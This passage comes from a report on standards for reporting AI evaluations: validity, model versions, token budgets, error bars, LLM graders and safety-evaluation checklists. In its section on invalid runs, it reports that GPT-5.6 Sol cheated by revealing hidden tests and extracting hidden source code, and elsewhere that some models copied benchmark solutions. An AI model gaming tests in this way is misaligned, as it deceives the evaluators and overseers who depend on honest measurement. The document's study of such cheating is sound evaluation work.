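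A stronger argument compares scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these tests should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Checking this requires results from many models, so it is a job for the benchmark's creators or other researchers. Someone testing one model can link to that analysis and explain any difference in how their own test used the benchmark.

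### The model and the conditions of the test

Carro and colleagues separate a system's identity, such as its name, version and any fine-tuning, from its operating context, such as the access route, settings, tools and budget, and a report needs to describe both.

Reporting the exact version of a model prevents readers from mistaking two models for one. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six of ten. AISI explained that it had received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. Chance alone could produce that difference in ten attempts, but the newer checkpoint also completed an attack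 on a second simulated network, which no model had done before. Readers who saw only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" and the two scores could not tell that AISI had tested two models.

The access route matters because a chat product may add its own instructions and tools, while an API, through which other software sends requests, may not. Reasoning settings belong in the same entry because they can also affect results, as when Astra's scores varied with the level of effort.

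#### Budgets

The fourth item covers everything the evaluators put around the model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit AI safety organisation CAIS, is a good example. It names the harness, mentions the faults CAIS fixed, documents the hardware, and describes how CAIS checked the setup by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4.

Budgets are easy to omit from a report, and their effect on scores varies greatly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far more tokens (words or parts of words) than usual and let them submit many answers to each task. The table compares scores at the usual and larger budgets.

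| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

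The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gains on the top two benchmarks differed widely between models. Even so, a low score obtained with a small budget could badly understate a model's ability in mathematics but measure its ability on HealthBench fairly accurately.

A small budget can still be a sensible choice, as long as evaluators report it. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress in hacking over time. It explains that this limit makes results comparable but understates what the newest models can do.

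#### Elicitation and attempts

The fifth item covers how hard evaluators tried to bring out the ability, how many attempts the model had, and how they chose the answer that counted. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, the share of tasks solved fell on most benchmarks.

A report should state separately whether the model received feedback between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Which figure is more realistic depends on the claim, because a hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, while someone working on an open scientific question has nobody to check the answer.

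Readers also need to know whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

*g* = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

which estimates the points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the run. They describe growth below 1 as weak. The imagined Model X rose from 57% to 60%, so *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10, and the 60% is probably an underestimate of what the model could do with more tokens. In the real experiments, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget. An evaluator who publishes the score at half the budget gives readers enough to make this calculation, at no extra cost.

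The formula shows only whether more tokens would help. A better prompt or harness might raise a score that more tokens no longer improve, so the evaluator still has to describe what else the team tried.

### The benchmark and its defects

The sixth item begins with the version and date of the benchmark, because some tests change after release. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

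Evaluators should also report any checks for contamination, which is a model's exposure to the test questions, or close copies of them, before the test. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators keep some questions private and search common training data for the source material. For GSM8K, they also suggest adding a canary string, an unusual piece of text that makes leaked copies easy to find. They cite work in which models did markedly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the models had been trained on the originals. Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they will often have to report that contamination is unknown.

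#### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro shows why an evaluation report should include known defects. Its tasks come from the histories of real software projects. The model reads a description of a change and writes the code for it, which software then checks with tests the model has not seen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended the benchmark as a replacement for an older one that was increasingly contaminated. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

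In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

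Most of the faults cause correct work to fail. Some tests require details that the description never mentions, some descriptions omit whole requirements, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining fault is that some tests check too little and let incomplete changes pass.

OpenAI's own figures show that the best-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks, so the defects don't only lower scores. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score between 65.9% and 72.6%, but the best score was 80.3%. Tests that check too little can't account for all the broken tasks the model passed. By the agents' count, such tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the model passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of it. By the engineers' count, the figures were 9.4% and at least 14.4%.

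The model must therefore have met some requirements that the description left out or got wrong. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or it may have found or remembered the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

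OpenAI's audit did not closely review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some of those may be broken too. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since the benchmark ranks its models against its competitors'. However, another audit reached a similar figure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That category does not cover tests that check too little. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's counts come to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of that range.

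The entry on defects should carry a date, so that later readers know to look for newer findings. For example, an evaluator who used SWE-bench Pro in March could not have cited an audit from July. Anyone with a list of the faulty tasks can report the score both with and without them. Removing them without saying so would make the score impossible to compare with earlier ones.

### The evaluators and the runs they left out

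Under the seventh item, a report names the people or organisation that ran the test, who paid, who supplied access to the model, and whether the developer could review or block publication. Calling an evaluator "independent" is not enough, because an outside evaluator may still depend on a developer for money or early access. These disclosures take little space. Bean and colleagues list the funding of individual authors in their acknowledgements, including a grant from Meta for research on evaluating language models. Readers can take that grant into account without assuming it makes the review wrong.

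The eighth item covers changes to the plan and runs omitted from the report. Disclosing these exposes selective reporting, such as running a model at six settings and publishing only the best score. The item also covers runs repeated because of technical failures. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, report that they repeated every run in which a single request to the model took more than 90 minutes. This seems reasonable, but an evaluator who repeated only the disappointing runs could inflate a score considerably. Evaluators who had no plan should state that in the report.

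### A record for Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's account from April 2026 is a real case for testing the draft. It describes models attacking The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

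The table judges only what AISI published on that page, with the eight items split into 16 answers.

| Core item | What the account contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it has access | Reported |
| Decision | Security advice for organisations, but no decision that the result informed | Partial |
| Construct | Linking dozens of steps into one attack across several computers | Reported |
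| Argument that the tasks measure it | Why tests of single skills are insufficient, and how the range differs from real networks, but no evidence that success carries over | Partial |
| Model version | Name and announcement date, but no checkpoint | Partial |
| Access route and reasoning settings | Nothing | Absent |
| Harness, tools and prompts | AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, but the harness and wording are missing | Partial |
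| Token and time budgets | 100 million tokens, with no word on time | Partial |
| Attempts | Ten, with the number of runs for each comparison model | Reported |
| Elicitation effort | Progress continued up to the token limit, but nothing on what else AISI tried | Partial |
| Benchmark version | Name, number of steps and a reference to a paper on the range, but no version | Partial |
| Contamination checks | Nothing | Absent |
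| Known defects | Ways in which the range is easier than a real target, but nothing on shortcuts or scoring errors | Partial |
| Evaluator | AISI, which also built the range | Reported |
| Funding, terms of access and conflicts | Nothing | Absent |
| Departures and unreported runs | Nothing | Absent |

Four answers are complete, eight are partial and four are missing. AISI did best on the limits of its claim, which matter most to a general reader. It explains that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result cannot show whether the model could attack a well-defended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also says that tests of this kind should include active defenders.

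AISI also discloses where its comparisons are uneven. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget, while several older models had only five runs beyond 10 million tokens. Readers can therefore see that the older models' averages are less certain beyond that point. The statistical items cover how to express this uncertainty. Whether the model's safeguards were active belongs in a safety module.

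The missing checkpoint caused the most trouble later. In April, AISI wrote that the model's progress continued up to the 100-million-token limit and would probably continue beyond it. In June, McFadyen and colleagues, all from AISI, found that "Mythos Preview" levelled off before that limit. The findings seem to conflict until the reader learns from the June paper that it used the newer checkpoint.

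The same paper also says that the software in AISI's hacking tests showed models whether they had completed the whole task but gave no signal of partial progress. The April account omits this. AISI's staff probably had most of the other missing details too, and they could have added them in a one-page table below the post, where general readers could ignore it.

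## Reporting scores and their uncertainty

A score is hard to interpret unless the report explains how the evaluators produced it. Suppose Model X takes a reading test and answers 160 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, for a score of 80%. The test has 40 passages with five questions each. The table lists what a report should include with the score and how a careful evaluator might report each item.

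| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | One point for choosing the option in the answer key, none otherwise |
| Grader and its validation | Software compared the answers with the key. We checked 50 by hand and found no errors. |
| Tasks and runs | 200 questions in 40 groups, one run each |
| Failed or invalid runs | Two requests timed out, and we repeated them. |
| Interval and method | 80%, with a 95% interval of 70.4% to 89.6%, from a standard error that allows for the groups |
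| Baselines | Guessing among four options would score about 25%. Model Y scored 84% on the same questions. |
| Comparisons made | One, between Models X and Y |

The baseline matters because 80% would be far less impressive on a true-or-false test, where guessing scores 50%. The other answers need more explanation.

### Standard errors and groups of questions

Another 200 questions of the same kind might be slightly easier or harder, so Model X's score is only an estimate. Its standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong:

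SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For Model X, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for Model X is 80% ± 5.5 points. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

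This formula assumes that the questions are independent. But a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation between scores in the same group. When every group has *m* questions and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

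design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With groups of five questions and a within-group correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3 to 4.9 points, and the interval widens to ±9.6 points. Model X's 200 answers give about as much precision as 67 independent ones would.

The size of the clustering correction varies between tests. In Miller's results for Anthropic's models, it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but added only about 10% on another reading test, RACE-H. Readers can't guess the right correction, so evaluators should use a clustered standard error and report the number of question groups.

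### Small numbers of runs

The usual interval is unreliable for small samples. If a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked the method on simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for *z* = 1.96 is

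(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and 0% to 28% for no successes out of ten. A model that never completed a dangerous task in ten attempts may therefore still be able to complete it some of the time. For 160 correct answers out of 200 independent questions, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, almost the same as the usual interval.

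AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network. The older one succeeded in three of ten runs (Wilson interval 11% to 60%) and the newer one in six of ten (31% to 83%). Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct test is better. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six and three would have occurred about 37% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this task, or that the two were equally good. AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

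### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

An interval also depends on what evaluators are trying to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

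Both usually have much the same estimate, the average score, but different margins of error. Suppose evaluators run each of *n* independent questions *K* times. Let *W* be the average variance between runs of the same question, and *B* the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. Miller's breakdown of the variance then gives

variance for benchmark accuracy = *W*/(*nK*)

variance for generalized accuracy = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

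More runs reduce only the terms that contain *K*. If Model X always gave the same answers, *W* would be zero and its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 80%. However often the evaluators repeated the test, the margin for its generalized accuracy would still be ±5.5 points, or ±9.6 after accounting for the groups. An evaluator who ran the 200 questions five times and treated the results as 1,000 independent answers would report ±2.5 points, which would be wrong for both benchmark and generalized accuracy.

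NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence for a broader difference is weak. An evaluator can use benchmark accuracy to claim that one model did better on a particular test, but claiming that it is better at science requires generalized accuracy and the assumption that the questions resemble a random sample of science questions.

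#### The mixed-model method

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a more precise way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model. This is a statistical model, not a language model. In a simple version, the probability *P* that language model *m* answers question *i* correctly follows

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a*ₘ + *b*ᵢ

where *a*ₘ is the language model's ability and *b*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The method is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the values for the questions as random draws from a bell curve. Software estimates the abilities and the curve from all the answers, then averages over the curve to predict accuracy on similar questions.

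The researchers tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but its intervals were narrower.

The method also provides information that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions the models tended to get wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task had more consistent results on any one question but larger differences between questions, so trying to identify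 the questions that the models get wrong would help a user more with the table task.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, though the method includes some ways to check them. NIST does not claim that one formula suits every evaluation. A reporting standard should require evaluators to state which type of accuracy they estimated and how, but it should not require them to use a mixed model.

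### Comparing two models

Model Y scored 84% on the same 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the evaluators treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_X² + SE_Y²) = √(2.8² + 2.6²) = 3.8 points

Dividing the 4-point gap by 3.8 gives a *z*-score of about 1.0, which is below the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance at the 5% level.

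This comparison wastes information, because both models probably found many of the same questions easy or hard. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' question scores, the standard error becomes

√(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2*r* SE_X SE_Y)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, and *z* rises to about 1.5. At that correlation, one model is right and the other wrong on about 30 of the 200 questions. Model Y is right on 19 of these and Model X on 11. This is still weak evidence that Model Y is better, and allowing for the groups of questions could weaken it further.

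Evaluators can work out before a test whether it is large enough. Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ*, comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*δ*²

where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For Models X and Y, *v* is about 0.148, so detecting a 4-point gap would take about 725 independent questions.

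A reader with only two average scores and their standard errors has to use the weaker, unpaired test. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the result for every question, or at least the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone software library for such calculations and notes that every method in the library is decades old.

### Many comparisons and the best of many attempts

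At the 5% significance level, a comparison between two equally good models has about a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report that highlights one win should therefore state how many comparisons the evaluators made, including unpublished ones. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.25% level.

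The same problem arises when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Suppose ten versions are all truly 80% accurate and take the same test of 200 independent questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. On average, the best of them would score about 83%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites evidence that developers have picked their best result this way on a public leaderboard. Readers can allow for the selection only if they know how many versions the developer tested.

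Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 65% with ten attempts. Reports should therefore always state the number of attempts with the score.

### Checking automated graders

If Model X had to write out its answers, the evaluators might use another language model to grade them, and that grader could reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the grader's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

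Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A poor model that is right 10% of the time would appear to score 36%, because the grader would accept 9 of its 10 correct answers in every hundred, plus 27 of the 90 wrong ones. With this grader, scores are too high on average for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it. To correct a score *s*, Lee and colleagues use

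corrected score = (*s* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Correcting a score of 80% for the grader's mistakes gives 0.5/0.6, or 83%. To estimate the grader's two error rates, the evaluators need people to mark a sample of the same answers. If that sample has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the interval around the 83% would be about ±13 points, more than twice the ±5.5 that an evaluator would report by ignoring the grader's mistakes. These calculations assume that the 200 questions are independent.

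According to Lee and colleagues, evaluators can check a grader once and apply the same correction to every model if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the mistakes clearly also varied with the model being graded. Fiedler measured graders by *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. In this study, a shared correction could even make the weaker model appear better with high statistical confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* separately for each model. This requires more marking by hand, which removes some of the savings from automation, but without it a comparison may reflect differences in the grader's accuracy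 rather than differences between the models.

The choice of grader also affects the score. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Most responses were clearly safe, but the graders disagreed about borderline ones. Differences involving the grader accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise found that differences between graders dominated the variance on MT-Bench. Messing's safety test used only 36 prompts and responses from four models, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

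On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Adding questions will therefore usually make a test with an answer key more precise, but when a language model grades the answers, adding a second or third grader may help more. Across Messing's safety test and a test on political content, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. If evaluators use only one grader, they should at least state that the interval leaves out variation between graders.

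### Runs that fail or break the rules

Some runs produce no valid result because the software crashes, time runs out or the model cheats. Suppose ten of Model X's 40 wrong answers were crashes. If the evaluators count these as failures, the score is 160 out of 200, or 80%. If they exclude them, it is 160 out of 190, or 84%, which closes the gap with Model Y. A report should give the number of invalid runs and the rule for scoring them, preferably one the evaluators set in advance.

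The rule made a far larger difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

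| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

We cannot tell from any of these rules what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for exploiting a fault in the test. Discarding the attempts counts them as neither, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

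The intervals don't cover this uncertainty either. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours each fall outside the other's interval. Each interval shows how precise the estimate would be if its rule were right. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement and published all of them, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the rule. An evaluator who published only one could have placed the model anywhere from roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6 to far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

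METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators should therefore report the exact wording of both along with the cheating rate. They should also explain how they looked for cheating, because the less carefully they look, the more cheating they will count as success.

### Reliability across repeated runs

An average can also hide whether a model succeeds on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind the Princeton comment to NIST, now cover 15 models. They ran each task five times and measured outcome consistency as

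*C* = average over tasks of (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task *t*. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task gets the maximum of 1 for it, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. The steady agent that always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 would therefore score 1. The erratic agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.4², or 0.16, if evaluators could run it indefinitely.

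With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, because it would sometimes look more consistent than it is. With a single run, every agent would score 1. A report should therefore give the number of runs beside each consistency score, and scores based on different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. The report should also include the formula. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it.

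The researchers found only modest consistency even in recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied considerably, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for a general assistant. The other benchmark was a 26-task version of τ-bench without the known marking errors. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and other harnesses could give quite different results.

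For models that allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. Results still varied, partly because of small rounding differences in the computers running the model. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that people who use a higher temperature may see less reliable behaviour. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Evaluators should test the settings that people will use, and run each question several times for a more precise score.

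Publishing the number of successes and runs for each task would let readers calculate the average, the consistency score and the chance of succeeding on every attempt. It would not tell them how bad the failures were. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

One reliability evaluation of AI agents gives a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and the worst a severity of 1. It leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that exposes private customer data in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, and so would an agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of them. A company choosing between the two would need the number of violations at each level of severity.

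## Additional items for safety evaluations, and details that cannot be published

Safety evaluations need a module of extra reporting items. To judge whether a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge is cause for concern, readers need to know who might misuse the model, what score would count as dangerous, and whether the model's safeguards were on during the test, as well as the model's exact version, its harness and the margin of error. Safety evaluations also need rules for details that would help an attacker if evaluators published them.

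### How STREAM was made

The most detailed checklist of this kind is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Stanford, the research institute GovAI and elsewhere published in August 2025. It covers only benchmarks that assess the risk of chemical and biological misuse.

The team started with chemical and biological weapons partly because benchmarks are common in model reports. Security specialists have also studied these weapons for a long time, and experts seem to agree more about which abilities would be dangerous in this field than in most others. The team's limited time was the other reason. The researchers thought STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or to AI systems that improve themselves, but version 1 was still the latest in October 2025.

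Three lead authors each wrote a draft, building on a checklist that their colleague Luca Righetti had used to analyse earlier reports. They merged the drafts and asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. The paper describes their feedback but no votes, so readers can't tell how much support each item had. Five people then tested a late draft on two model reports, and the team clarified the wording that these testers found unclear.

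The team also changed or removed items that biosecurity experts and people familiar with company testing considered too sensitive. This makes the list practical, but it means that companies' views of what they could publish helped shape it.

### The 28 criteria and their grades

| Group | Criteria | What the model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat that the test concerns, the scores that would suggest danger or safety, a sample question and answer |
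| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, how experts made and checked the answer key, details of human or automated graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model versions, the safeguards and any attempts to get past them, the methods used to bring out the ability |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs, results under other conditions |
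| Baselines | 5 | Who took the test for comparison, how they scored and under what conditions, or a reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time for review, any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a typical test has to meet at most 23 of the 28. For example, a test with human graders can skip the three criteria on automated graders.

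Each criterion has a minimum and a full version. For example, the minimum for the sample question criterion is one question with an answer, with any dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. The full version also requires a statement on whether the question is typical of the test. A report gets one point for meeting the full version, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise.

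STREAM treats a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. That is a very high bar, and weighting the criteria equally obscures which ones matter most. A report loses one point whether it omits a forecast of the model's future performance or the state of its safeguards. A cross-domain standard would be better if it required the safeguard item and made the forecast optional.

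Like any reporting standard, STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. For example, an evaluator who did not compare an automated grader with human graders can still get full credit by saying so and briefly explaining why. STREAM warns against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

A model report earns no credit for information that appears only in other documents. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their paper, the developer has to repeat those scores in the model report. This is more work than linking to a reusable description of the test, but busy officials may never follow the link. A sensible compromise is to link to the full description and repeat the few facts readers need to interpret the score, such as the number of questions and the human baseline.

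### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded most of the tests separately, all three settled any differences together, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. (Only one person did the first grading of Google's report.)

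Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. The documentation of individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. For the best-documented tests in the other two reports, the figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google.

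None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Details that look minor can change a conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models on the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology. (OpenAI could not have known SecureBio's recommendation,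 which came out after the report.)

Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to theirs.

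These grades do not measure whether developers follow STREAM, because all three reports came out before it did. The graders picked unusually detailed reports, so others from that period were probably worse. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

### Which criteria fit other dangers

Most of STREAM's criteria on questions, graders, elicitation and scores overlap with the core and statistical items, and they apply to a hacking test as well as to a virology test. The criteria on threats and baselines need new content for each danger, and the table lists possible content.

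| Danger | Who or what could cause the harm | Useful human comparison | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | An attacker with a stated level of skill and access | Time a professional needs for the same attack | The target's defences, and whether anyone was watching |
| Autonomy | The model itself, acting beyond its instructions | Time a skilled engineer or researcher needs | The model's permissions, tools and supervision |
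| Persuasion | Someone running a political or fraudulent campaign | Trained human persuaders given the same task | Who the audience was, and how long the effect lasted |

Persuasion evaluations fit the reporting standards worst. They measure a change in what people believe or do, so there is no answer key, and the report needs the same details about participants as an uplift study.

STREAM also lacks criteria for reporting whether the model recognised the test, what it did outside the task, and on what terms outside evaluators worked. These subjects matter greatly when models act on their own, so a safety module should cover them.

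### A safety module

| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause the harm, with what skill and resources, and which step the test represents |
| Threshold | The result that would count as dangerous, when the evaluators set it, and how they treat uncertainty |
| Safeguards | Which were on and off, and how hard the evaluators tried to get past them |
| Released version | Whether the public received the model that the evaluators tested, and any known differences |
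| Recognition of the test | How the evaluators looked for signs of it, and how often they found them |
| Baselines | The skills, scores and working conditions of people who did the same tasks |
| Decision | What the developer did because of the result, how long staff had to consider it, and who disagreed |
| Outside evaluators | Their access to the model, their working time, and any limits on what they could publish |
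| Unsanctioned actions | Anything the model did beyond its permission, and how the evaluators responded |

#### Threats and thresholds

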